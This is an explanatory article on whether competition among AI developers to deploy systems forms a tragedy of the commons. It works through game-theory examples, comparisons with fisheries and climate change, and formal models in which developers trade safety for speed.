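# The AI deployment race as a tragedy of the commons

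## How sensible releases can add up to an unsafe result

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to deploy new systems first. Some economists and philosophers argue that this competition can end in a tragedy of the commons, in which people who share something each act rationally but all end up worse off. A developer that releases a system early gets all of the gain, including revenue, users, data and perhaps a lead over its rivals. If the system then fails unexpectedly, the damage may reach every developer and many other people, so the company that released it bears only part of the harm. Each developer can therefore have good reason to release a system before anyone understands how it fails, even when all of them would be better off if they all waited.

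The argument dates from at least 2019, when Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to pause the training of their strongest models. The philosopher Tim Juvshik then explained in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* why a company that paused alone would mostly benefit those that did not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a separate risk because developers or states that race for advantage are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Establishing whether real developers are in this position requires evidence beyond the argument itself.

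### The basic terms

Deployment means putting an AI system to use on real tasks. The familiar form is public release, but developers also deploy systems inside their own companies, for instance to write software. This internal deployment can benefit a developer even without customers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that a laboratory with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on the next version. When developers release an AI system, they do not know all its failure modes (the particular ways it can go wrong), because much of its behaviour emerges from training rather than design. Testing finds some failure modes, but others appear only in use.

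An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who decides. The standard example is factory smoke.

The remaining terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a party a better result than any alternative, whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes how two countries can get stuck in an equilibrium that neither can leave by itself without losing out, though both would gain by changing course together.

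A prisoner's dilemma combines these elements. In the story that gave the game its name, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The usual name for larger groups is a collective action problem, which Askell and colleagues define as a situation in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

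### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have a new system ready and must choose whether to release it now or test it for longer. Releasing now earns a developer $4 million but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of the five $200 million. Testing longer earns nothing for now and adds no risk. These numbers are made up and are the same for all five developers.

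A developer deciding whether to release weighs a gain of 4 against a loss of 2 (one percent of 200), so releasing leaves it 2 ahead. It may lose far more than 2 from its rivals' releases, but that loss is the same whether it releases or waits.

| Other developers that release | Result of waiting | Result of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | −6 |

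In every row, a developer's payoff is 2 higher if it releases than if it waits, so releasing is a dominant strategy. If all five release, the chance of disaster rises by five percentage points and each developer gets 4 − 10 = −6, compared with 0 if all five had waited. Universal release is still an equilibrium, because if only one developer went back to testing, its payoff would fall from −6 to −8.

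A single release earns its developer 4 but creates expected losses of 10 across the five developers, 8 of which fall on the other four. Each company gains from moving faster and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, which Gan (2026) calls the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

A developer has reason to release even if it trusts its rivals. If it is certain that the other four will wait, it still gains 2 by releasing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a strategy is dominant, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose it. Better information about rivals' plans would therefore not change the developer's choice, and neither would an unenforceable promise.

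In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling asked for the smallest group whose members gain by holding back even if everyone else carries on. With these numbers, the answer is three. If three developers wait and two release, the three lose 4 each instead of the 6 they would lose if all five released, and the other two break even. If only two wait, they still lose 6 each. Even the group of three is hard to hold together, because any member that leaves cuts its own loss from 4 to 2. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer, brings all five to 0.

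In this example, a developer that releases early is closer to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a "foul dealer" than to a free rider, the more common description. A free rider enjoys a benefit that others have provided, while a foul dealer gains by making others worse off. Each early release takes 2 from every developer that is still testing, so a careful developer loses 2 for each rival that releases early, in addition to forgoing its own gain from an early release.

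All of this assumes that each release adds the same risk, however many others have gone ahead. If instead the five systems share a fault, and a single release exposes everyone to it, the first release adds all five percentage points and later ones add nothing. Each developer still gets −6 if all release and 0 if all wait. But a developer that released alone would now get 4 − 10 = −6, so while the others wait, it does best to wait too. Once anyone has released, waiting yields −10 and releasing yields −6, so the others do best to release as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has a safe equilibrium, in which all wait, and an unsafe one, in which all release, so assurance that the others will wait matters more than punishment for releasing.

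A forum essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that the race to build superhuman AI has this second shape whenever disaster is likely enough or bad enough. For example, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The essay assumes that only one system can win the race, so a second builder adds nothing to the danger. That assumption may fit a contest for a single decisive invention, but it fits ordinary commercial releases less well, since separate systems can each fail in their own way and the risks accumulate.

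### Harm among developers and harm to the public

The calculations so far have left out harm to the public. If an early release earned 12 instead of 4, with the same five developers and the same disaster, releasing would still be dominant, and each developer would net 12 − 10 = 2 when all five released. They would all prefer this to waiting, so there would be no tragedy among the developers, and they would turn down an agreement to hold back. But if the disaster would also cost the public 10,000, the five-percentage-point increase in its probability would create an expected public loss of 500, compared with a combined profit of 10 for the developers.

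People often run these two problems together, and the arithmetic shows where they separate. One release costs the developer that makes it 2 in expected losses, the five developers together 10, and everybody together 110. If an early release earns less than 2, nobody releases. Between 2 and 10, each developer releases and all of them regret the result; an enforceable agreement among them would cure that, and would spare the public its 500 as a by-product. Between 10 and 110, the developers are content and bystanders carry the loss. No agreement among developers would help there, because they have nothing to agree about. Above 110 the gain exceeds the expected cost to everyone, though the public still bears its share of the risk unless someone compensates it. (What users gain from earlier access would lower that last threshold.)

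Choi and colleagues make the same distinction in a model of two firms deciding when to deploy. They compare what competing firms do with what would maximise the firms' joint profit, and then compare joint profit with the welfare of society. To align the firms' joint interest with society's, the law must set liability so that the ratio of harm firms do not pay for to harm they do pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to profit. To align each firm's interest with the joint interest, policy has to reduce the advantage of moving first or make the firms' systems less alike. Gan also separates joint from social interests, saying that his common rule maximises what the companies jointly stand to gain but is not a social optimum, because it excludes losses outside the companies.

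Liability is limited by what a company can pay, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to disasters larger than that. If a developer owns only 200, no court can collect a fifth of 10,000 from it after a disaster.

A firm can harm bystanders even without a rival. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a single firm whose use of AI increases its exposure to cyberattack. It finds that when part of the loss from a breach falls outside the firm, the socially best level of deployment is no higher than the level the firm chooses, and may be lower. Conversely, firms can hurt one another while the public gains. A price war is a collective action problem among sellers, as Askell and colleagues observe, but buyers benefit from it, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. So a pact that benefits competing AI developers is good for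 the public only if it limits something that also harms outsiders.

Adding competitors can turn a race that benefits every developer into one that harms them all. At a gain of 12, five developers all profit if everyone releases, six break even, and seven all lose. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar threshold in a much fuller model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking work people do. The firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose.

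An agreement is harder to reach when developers have unequal prospects. One of the five might expect 15 from an early release, perhaps because it is likely to win the prize for being first, while the others still expect 4. If all five release, the favourite ends with 5 and the others with −6, so the other four want an agreement and the favourite does not. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concedes that a likely winner may see no tragedy, only a rational pursuit of dominance, but argues that a catastrophic enough loss makes the race a tragedy for the winner as well. For example, if each developer would lose 320 in a disaster instead of 200, the favourite ends with 15 − 16 = −1, and releasing is still dominant for all five. But a favourite that believes it would lose only 200 will still refuse an agreement.

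### What the developers share

Garrett Hardin's example of a commons was a pasture that herders overgraze. Elinor Ostrom replied that users often manage such resources well by making their own rules. AI developers share no resource as visible as a pasture, and accounts differ on what their commons is.

On one account, the commons is a safety margin, the amount of risk the industry can run before something goes badly wrong for everyone. Each release in the five-developer example uses up one percentage point of that margin. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, accordingly treats restraint as a public good, which benefits every player no matter who supplies it. In his model, the least careful player alone determines the chance of catastrophe, so restraint by the others does not reduce the risk unless that player also holds back.

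Public trust is another candidate for the shared resource. A bad failure by one company could turn customers and legislators against all of them, including those whose systems work. Askell and colleagues mention a related harm, reduced trust in online sources, which is too diffuse to pin on any one company, but they don't mean trust in the AI industry. Public trust also explains fewer cases than the safety margin does, because an accident in internal deployment can do damage without reducing public trust, at least for a while, if nobody outside the company hears about it.

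A third possibility is time to learn. Safety research takes months, and its findings protect later systems as well as present ones. Gan measures this by the "value of a month", the reduction in danger that one more month of delay brings. In his illustrative calibration, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. A developer that releases early puts pressure on its rivals to stop testing, so it uses up their time to learn as well as its own. This account fits the choice in the example most directly, because each developer gives up further testing when it releases.

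None of these accounts assumes that any developer has bad intentions. Five developers that together add five percentage points to the chance of a disaster none of them wants can fairly be called reckless, but the word describes their joint outcome and need not describe anyone's state of mind. Polborn uses "recklessness" in this sense, to mean how loose the restrictions are that rational players choose in equilibrium, and he shows that they can be very loose even when every player fears the catastrophe far more than it values winning. Schelling took his title from an example of the same problem among hockey players. After Teddy Green suffered a severe head injury in 1969, *Newsweek* reported on why professionals still played without helmets. One player said that playing without one was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear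 helmets.

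## Comparison with fisheries, climate and other shared resources

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where the same logic applies as with the hockey players' helmets. Each herder asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin valued at nearly +1. The animal would add to overgrazing, but all the herders would share that damage, so he would bear only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. The other herders do the same, and together they ruin the pasture.

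Hardin credited the example to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, who compared a common with a private field. In the passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, cattle that a man adds to his own field take their food from the cattle he already has there, while cattle he adds to a common take most of it from other people's cattle.

Hardin's main subject was population growth, but he opened with the nuclear arms race. He cited Wiesner and York, who had concluded that science and technology alone could not stop the great powers from becoming better armed and less secure. Hardin thought commons problems also needed a change in social arrangements, and he did not trust appeals to conscience. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his examples included taxes and parking meters. On this view, better safety techniques alone would not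 end an AI race, because each developer would still have to choose to spend time on them.

Hardin's herders never talk to one another, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities whose members did talk, made rules and kept shared resources going for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a household could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* that it is an "unmanaged commons" that ends in ruin.

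Ostrom drew eight design principles from the communities that succeeded. She was writing about pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation.

| Ostrom's principle | Could a handful of AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Mostly, while few companies can build the strongest systems |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Partly; nobody knows how much testing is enough |
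| Users take part in making the rules | Yes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | With difficulty, especially for internal deployment |
| Penalties that rise with repeated or serious breaches | Not without outside help |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes, for instance through an agreed arbitrator |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Uncertain, because of antitrust law |
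| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | Partly; governments would have to supply the upper layers |

Monitoring and penalties are the weak points. Törbel's rule was easy to police because neighbours could count cows. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes AI development as close to impossible to verify, since developers can copy software and train systems in secret, but it suggests that controls on computing power could make verification partly possible. Regulators could then count computing power as the neighbours counted cows. That would indicate how large a system is, but they could learn little from it about how long anyone tested the system.

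### What kind of good is safety?

Economists distinguish common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, from public goods, such as lighthouses. It is hard to keep people from using either, but one person's use of a common-pool resource leaves less for everyone else, while use of a public good does not.

Protection from an AI disaster is a public good, because one developer can benefit from it without leaving less for others. The industry's safety margin can be a common-pool resource if it has a definite limit, for instance if governments would shut the industry down after a certain number of serious accidents. If there is no such limit, or nobody knows where it is, early release looks more like pollution.

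Hardin treated pollution as a commons in reverse, in which people put something harmful in instead of taking something useful out. A factory owner finds that his share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of treating it, so he discharges it untreated. A developer that skips a month of testing makes a similar calculation. Private property can protect a pasture, but nobody can fence the air, so for pollution Hardin proposed laws and taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it.

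Climate change is the largest shared-resource problem of this kind, and Hardin's later article for Econlib lists the greenhouse effect among the results of using the atmosphere as a common dump. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it enters the air, so a government can tax emissions by the tonne or issue permits for them. AI releases have no such unit, because two systems of the same size may pose very different dangers, and their developers may not know which is worse.

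Public goods also differ in how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in 1983. Suppose three developers rate 9, 9 and 2 on a scale of care.

If protection depends on total effort, the level of protection is 20, and an extra unit of care adds the same protection whoever provides it. A shared collection of reports on failure modes works roughly like this, since each new report adds to what everyone knows. Each developer is tempted to read the reports without contributing any.

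If protection depends on the weakest contributor, and three developers contribute 9, 9 and 2, the level of protection is 2. The two careful developers gain nothing by moving from 9 to 10, and money spent on the third would do more good. In Hirshleifer's illustration, each resident of an island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Theft of AI systems may work this way, because if all three developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief can choose the one with the worst security. Polborn's model of the AI race also makes protection depend on the weakest contributor.

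If protection depends on the best contributor, its level is 9. A reliable method for finding hidden faults would be a good of this kind, because one developer could discover it and publish it for all. But the others can wait for the leader to do the work, and the leader may prefer to keep the method as a commercial advantage.

Developers who disagree about racing may be disagreeing about which of these cases they are in. A company that thinks safety depends on the best contributor can argue that it should stay in front, because the leader is best placed to solve the problem for everyone. If safety depends on the weakest contributor, its lead protects nobody unless the companies behind it are also careful. Real deployment probably mixes the cases, since one company may discover a good test, but the test only helps the systems of companies that run it.

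### The race to fish

Fisheries are the closest parallel to a deployment race, because competition there has led people to endanger themselves. Many American fisheries used to have a single catch limit for the whole fleet, and the season closed when the fleet reached it. No boat had a guaranteed share, so each crew tried to catch as much as possible before the closure, which led to short, frantic seasons known as derbies. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* gives Alaskan halibut in the early 1990s as the most famous case.

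*A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) describes how the race led crews to go out in dangerous weather, overload their boats, work around the clock and put off maintenance until the season ended. Fishing was already dangerous, with a fatality rate about 30 times the average for American industries, and severe weather contributed to 61 percent of fatal vessel accidents from 2000 to 2009. Managers tried to slow the fleets by restricting the size and power of boats, but fishers competed harder in whatever ways the rules still allowed.

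A fleet-wide catch limit can therefore protect the fish without protecting the people who catch them. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith point out in *Slowing the race to fish* that such a limit leaves the incentive to race in place and can make racing worse. As an alternative, the economist Francis Christy proposed in the 1970s dividing the total catch into individual quotas, also called catch shares. A boat with a quota can wait out a storm because its share of the catch is reserved.

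The evidence that quotas slow the race is good. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared each of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not, before and after the change. On average, fishers with catch shares took about one extra month to land 80 percent of the catch. In a handful of fisheries, the season became shorter. These tended to involve cheaper species that fishers caught alongside more valuable ones, perhaps because they caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the rest.

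Slower fishing also meant fewer trips in bad weather. In *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (2016), Pfeiffer and Gratz studied the sablefish fishery on the US West Coast, using fishing records and wind data. After quotas began, the average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered* adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent. Other safety measures may have contributed to the fall in incidents, so it is weaker evidence of the quotas' effect.

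Sablefish had an extreme derby, which made it a favourable case to study. Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated the analysis in eight fisheries, using comparison fisheries where they could find suitable ones. The average open season grew from 8 days to 214 for sablefish and from 4.5 days to 93 for red king crab. Risk-taking generally fell, though by different amounts. But in the West Coast groundfish trawl fishery, quotas removed rules that had spread fishing across the year, and crews packed their work into less time and took somewhat higher risks, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Catch Shares Improve Fishing Safety* (2022).

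The Atlantic scallop fishery allows a finer comparison because it went through an intermediate stage between open access and individual quotas. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated the expected revenue needed for a boat to start a trip on a high-wind day. It was about $2,260 under open access. It fell to about $1,530 during a two-year transition, when managers set quarterly catch limits for the whole fleet and closed the fishery once boats reached them. Under individual quotas it rose to about $6,030. Crews therefore demanded the least money for facing danger when they were competing for a limited catch that had not been divided among them.

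These results bear on an old argument about why fishers took such risks. Observers often said they loved danger, and fisheries scientists tended to blame greed and short-sightedness, while economists blamed the lack of secure rights to the catch. The scallop estimates show the same pattern among boats that qualified for quotas and stayed in the fishery. In most of the other fisheries, too, boats that fished both before and after the change had much the same results as the whole fleet. The departure of reckless captains therefore cannot explain most of the improvement. Many boats did leave, however, with the king crab fleet falling from 243 boats to 70, and critics of catch shares object that quotas end up with large companies at the expense of small ones.

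Fishing is a limited comparison for AI because a boat that sails into a storm takes fish from its rivals but endangers mainly its own crew. The race to fish is therefore strong evidence that people will cut safety margins under competition even when they bear the danger themselves, but weak evidence about a disaster that strikes everyone. Space debris is a closer comparison, since each launch can add fragments that threaten every satellite, including the launching company's own.

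Second, quotas work because officials can weigh fish and divide the catch in advance, but nobody can reserve customers or a technical lead for a developer that waits. If a government capped the industry's high-risk releases each year without dividing the cap among developers, it might recreate the derby, with each company hurrying to release before the cap was reached.

### Five conditions and a doubtful index

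*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares ten settings by rating each as Low, Medium, High or Extreme on five conditions, which it presents as jointly necessary and sufficient for a "structural tragedy". The paper doesn't rate fisheries separately, so the table below uses its ratings for commons in general.

| Condition | Fishery | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several parties decide independently | Boats in a fleet (Medium) | States and firms (High) | Companies, states and open-source groups (High) |
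| One party's choice harms the others | Each catch leaves fewer fish (Medium) | Emissions warm the whole planet (High) | Haste adds danger and pressure on rivals (High) |
| Going ahead pays, whatever others do | A boat that waits loses catch (Medium) | Cutting emissions raises a firm's costs (Medium) | A developer that waits may never catch up (Extreme) |
| All would gain if all held back | Stocks last and crews can avoid storms (Medium) | Less irreversible damage (Extreme) | Lower risk of catastrophe (Extreme) |
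| Enforcement is difficult | Officials can check landings (Medium) | No authority can compel states (High) | Software is easy to copy and hide (Extreme) |
| Index | 100 | 1,000 | 3,981 |

A remedy has to change at least one of the listed conditions. A pledge to behave responsibly changes none of them, while individual quotas changed the third by removing the reward for hurrying.

The index is harder to defend. The paper scores Low as 10, Medium as 100, High as 1,000 and Extreme as 10,000, multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. For AI the product is 10¹⁸, so the index is 3,981. That is only about four times the index for climate change, though the paper describes it as orders of magnitude worse. The AI ratings also assume systems at or above human level that could cause a catastrophe. If developers discount that danger, the paper puts the index at about 1,000, but its ratings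 for today's competition (four Highs and one Extreme) give about 1,585.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the number would be unreliable, because the scores are judgements and the gaps between them are a convention. The paper calls the scale heuristic and the choice of tenfold steps somewhat arbitrary. If each step doubled the score instead, AI would score about one and a half times as high as climate change. Small changes in the ratings also affect the comparison. The paper's definitions give Low to a few parties with stable identities, which fits a race among a handful of leading developers. If AI is rated Low on that factor, and High instead of Extreme on enforcement, it scores exactly 1,000 and ties with climate change.

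The third condition also has a problem. According to the paper, bank runs meet it, which would mean that each depositor does better by withdrawing, no matter what the others do. But a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw. A bank run is a stag hunt, which has one safe equilibrium and one unsafe one. If a stag hunt can pass the checklist as a case of dominance, the conclusion that AI developers face a dominant incentive to race needs separate support.

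### How AI differs from the older cases

AI differs from these cases in having few leading developers, which makes cooperation easier. Unlike a thousand herders, the heads of five companies can meet in one room and notice if one of them openly defects. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that entry barriers for AI are low, much lower than for nuclear weapons, so the group may not stay small. But it also describes how OpenAI changed its corporate form twice under pressure to raise money for computing power. Building a leading system is expensive even if copying one is cheap, and an agreement among a few developers could hold only while copies lag behind.

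The harm from AI may also come suddenly. A pasture thins before it fails, and fishery managers could see their seasons getting shorter. Communities like those Ostrom studied had years to notice damage and adjust their rules. An AI system might work well for months until an unusual task exposes a failure mode, and its good record would make further testing look unnecessary. Small accidents can serve as warnings if they resemble the large one. Otherwise, developers must decide how much risk to take without knowing where the threshold is. Researchers have also studied this situation in experiments.

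Being first matters much more in AI than in most commons. The boat that lands the most fish this week has no greater claim to next year's catch, and no country gains a lasting advantage by being the first to emit a tonne of carbon. But a developer that gets ahead may keep its customers and use its best system to build the next one. If this prize is large compared with the shared hazard, the race is more of a contest than a commons. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, however, argues that a lead may not last, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in early 2025 reached frontier-level reasoning with far more efficient training. A lead is worth less if others can soon match it, but companies that had seemed too far behind to compete then have a reason to join the race.

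The last difference is that developers disagree about the danger. Fishing crews knew that storms sink boats, and they raced anyway. An AI developer that believes disaster is very unlikely has no reason to want a common rule, even one that would bind all its rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that a milder tragedy would remain even then, because companies would still duplicate research, overspend on infrastructure and bid up the pay of scarce staff. Those losses fall mainly on the companies and their investors, and the staff presumably benefit from higher pay, so the public has little reason to want later releases on these grounds. To bring the doubters into an agreement, the other developers would have to persuade them that the danger is real, or propose a rule undemanding enough to accept without being persuaded.

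## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

The five developers in the opening example could only release or wait. Real developers also decide how careful to be, and several formal models assume that care slows them down. The models disagree about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, and most of their results depend on how much speed a developer gives up by being safe.

### When only the winner's safety matters

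Later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI works with probability 0.4 and causes a disaster with probability 0.6. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends before they finish.

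Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the strongest leads the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it stays behind if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

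For example, if the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would be no higher than the 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) it gets by letting the leader win. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

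A leader that is far enough ahead can choose total safety without losing its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between safety and a race to superintelligence. It includes a similar case, in which the frontrunner gives up nothing by choosing safety and racing would be suicidal for the laggard.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because a crowded field leaves the leader with a smaller lead. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). Information also tends to raise the risk. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

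| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Cutting safety changes the result only in a close race. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level for every race, so any cut also adds danger in the races it would have won anyway. Teams that know how their capabilities compare can cut safety only when it will change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to the first case, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

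Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. If µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom, a catastrophe that would hit every firm. They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

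A much smaller model, with made-up numbers, can illustrate the mechanism. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance of doom equals the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed. Doom costs every firm 100, and a winner that avoids doom gains 200. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take a year on average. Firms discount later results by 10 percent a year. The equilibria are as follows:

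| Firms sharing the pool | Chance of doom | Average years to AGI | Expected result for each firm when AGI arrives | Chance of doom if the pool doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 5.7 | +147 | 13.9% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 3.6 | +44 | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 3.0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.9% | 2.8 | −20 | 36.3% |

A firm with seven rivals loses more by slowing down than a firm with none, because it will probably lose the prize to a rival instead of just getting it later.

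In this example, the critical number of firms, above which they race although they expect to lose, is four. If one of the eight firms withdraws and the other seven carry on as before, the chance of doom is still 35.9 percent, but the firm that left has given up its one-in-eight chance of the prize, so it expects to lose 36 instead of 20. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda likewise writes that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

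The critical number of firms depends on the size of a firm's loss from doom relative to the prize for winning. In the small model, it equals 2 plus the prize divided by the loss. If the loss is larger than the prize, even three firms are too many.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they lower the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. The last column of the table shows the same pattern, although the changes are small with several firms. When deciding how much to hurry, a firm compares winning now with letting the race go on. With two firms, letting the race go on means an expected gain, since a firm that has not yet won may win later. Extra resources bring that gain closer and make it more valuable, so the firm has less reason to rush. With eight firms, letting the race go on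 means an expected loss. Extra resources bring the loss closer, and a firm can improve its position only by winning first, so it spends a larger share on speed. With four firms, the expected result of letting the race go on is zero, so bringing it closer does not change how much a firm hurries.

A limit on computing power could make a race between two firms more dangerous, even though it would slow them down. The same limit would make a race among eight firms slightly safer.

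According to the Harris School of Public Policy, rivals should also slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to safer development. In the small model, this happens because losing to a careful firm is less dangerous, so a rival has less to fear from letting the race continue. The commitment has to be credible because a firm that only announces restraint still gains by speeding up.

### Why the models disagree about extra rivals

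In Polborn's own model, described in the opening section, extra rivals make developers more careful. A race between two developers is the most dangerous, provided that no developer values winning more than it fears catastrophe. This result differs from that of the model with the critical number, which Polborn co-wrote, because the two models make different assumptions about careless developers that lose the race.

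Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. When five teams compete without knowing any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts safety has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Adding teams lowers that chance, but the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same, so cutting safety becomes more attractive.

In Polborn's model, the least careful player determines the risk, so a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's always adds danger, even if it goes on to lose. The benefit of loosening them shrinks as more players join, because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals.

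Which model fits depends on what the race is for. If one invention ends it, the losers' carelessness hardly matters. Polborn's assumption that losers matter suits ordinary commercial releases better, since each system can fail in its own way. His result is still not much comfort, because everyone choosing the loosest possible restrictions is always an equilibrium in his model, whatever the number of players. (He follows Hirshleifer in treating the safest equilibrium as the one that players would naturally settle on.)

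### When unsafe development spreads but does no harm

The models so far assume that developers calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whatever has worked for others. Two developers race over a series of rounds for a final prize, earning smaller amounts along the way. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers skip them and move at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

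In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Count the prize as 100 for a developer that wins it alone at the safe speed. Two safe developers finish together and get 50 each. If s is 1.5, an unsafe developer always beats a safe one, and the model values its win at 150 because the prize comes sooner. Two unsafe developers get 75 each. All the unsafe payoffs shrink by the risk of a setback:

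| Risk of a setback | Each of two safe developers | An unsafe developer against a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe |

When p is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here, developers as a group do better if all of them are safe. But safe behaviour spreads only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. The second condition is stricter because a safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one and has to make up for that with what it earns against other safe developers.

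When unsafe development carries a risk of between 33 and 78 percent, it spreads and leaves developers worse off, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 78 percent, the risk alone is enough to make developers act safely. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads but does the developers no harm. At 20 percent, for example, a rule that made both developers act safely would cut their payoffs from 60 to 50. A regulator therefore cannot tell just from seeing companies skip precautions that they are in a tragedy of the commons.

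This conclusion covers only the developers, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by developers' average payoff. At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers together earn 20 units more than two safe ones, and the expected number of setbacks is 0.4. If each setback also did the public more than 50 units of harm, the rule would be worth having, ignoring users' gains from getting the technology earlier. The danger threshold for regulation could then be far below 0.33.

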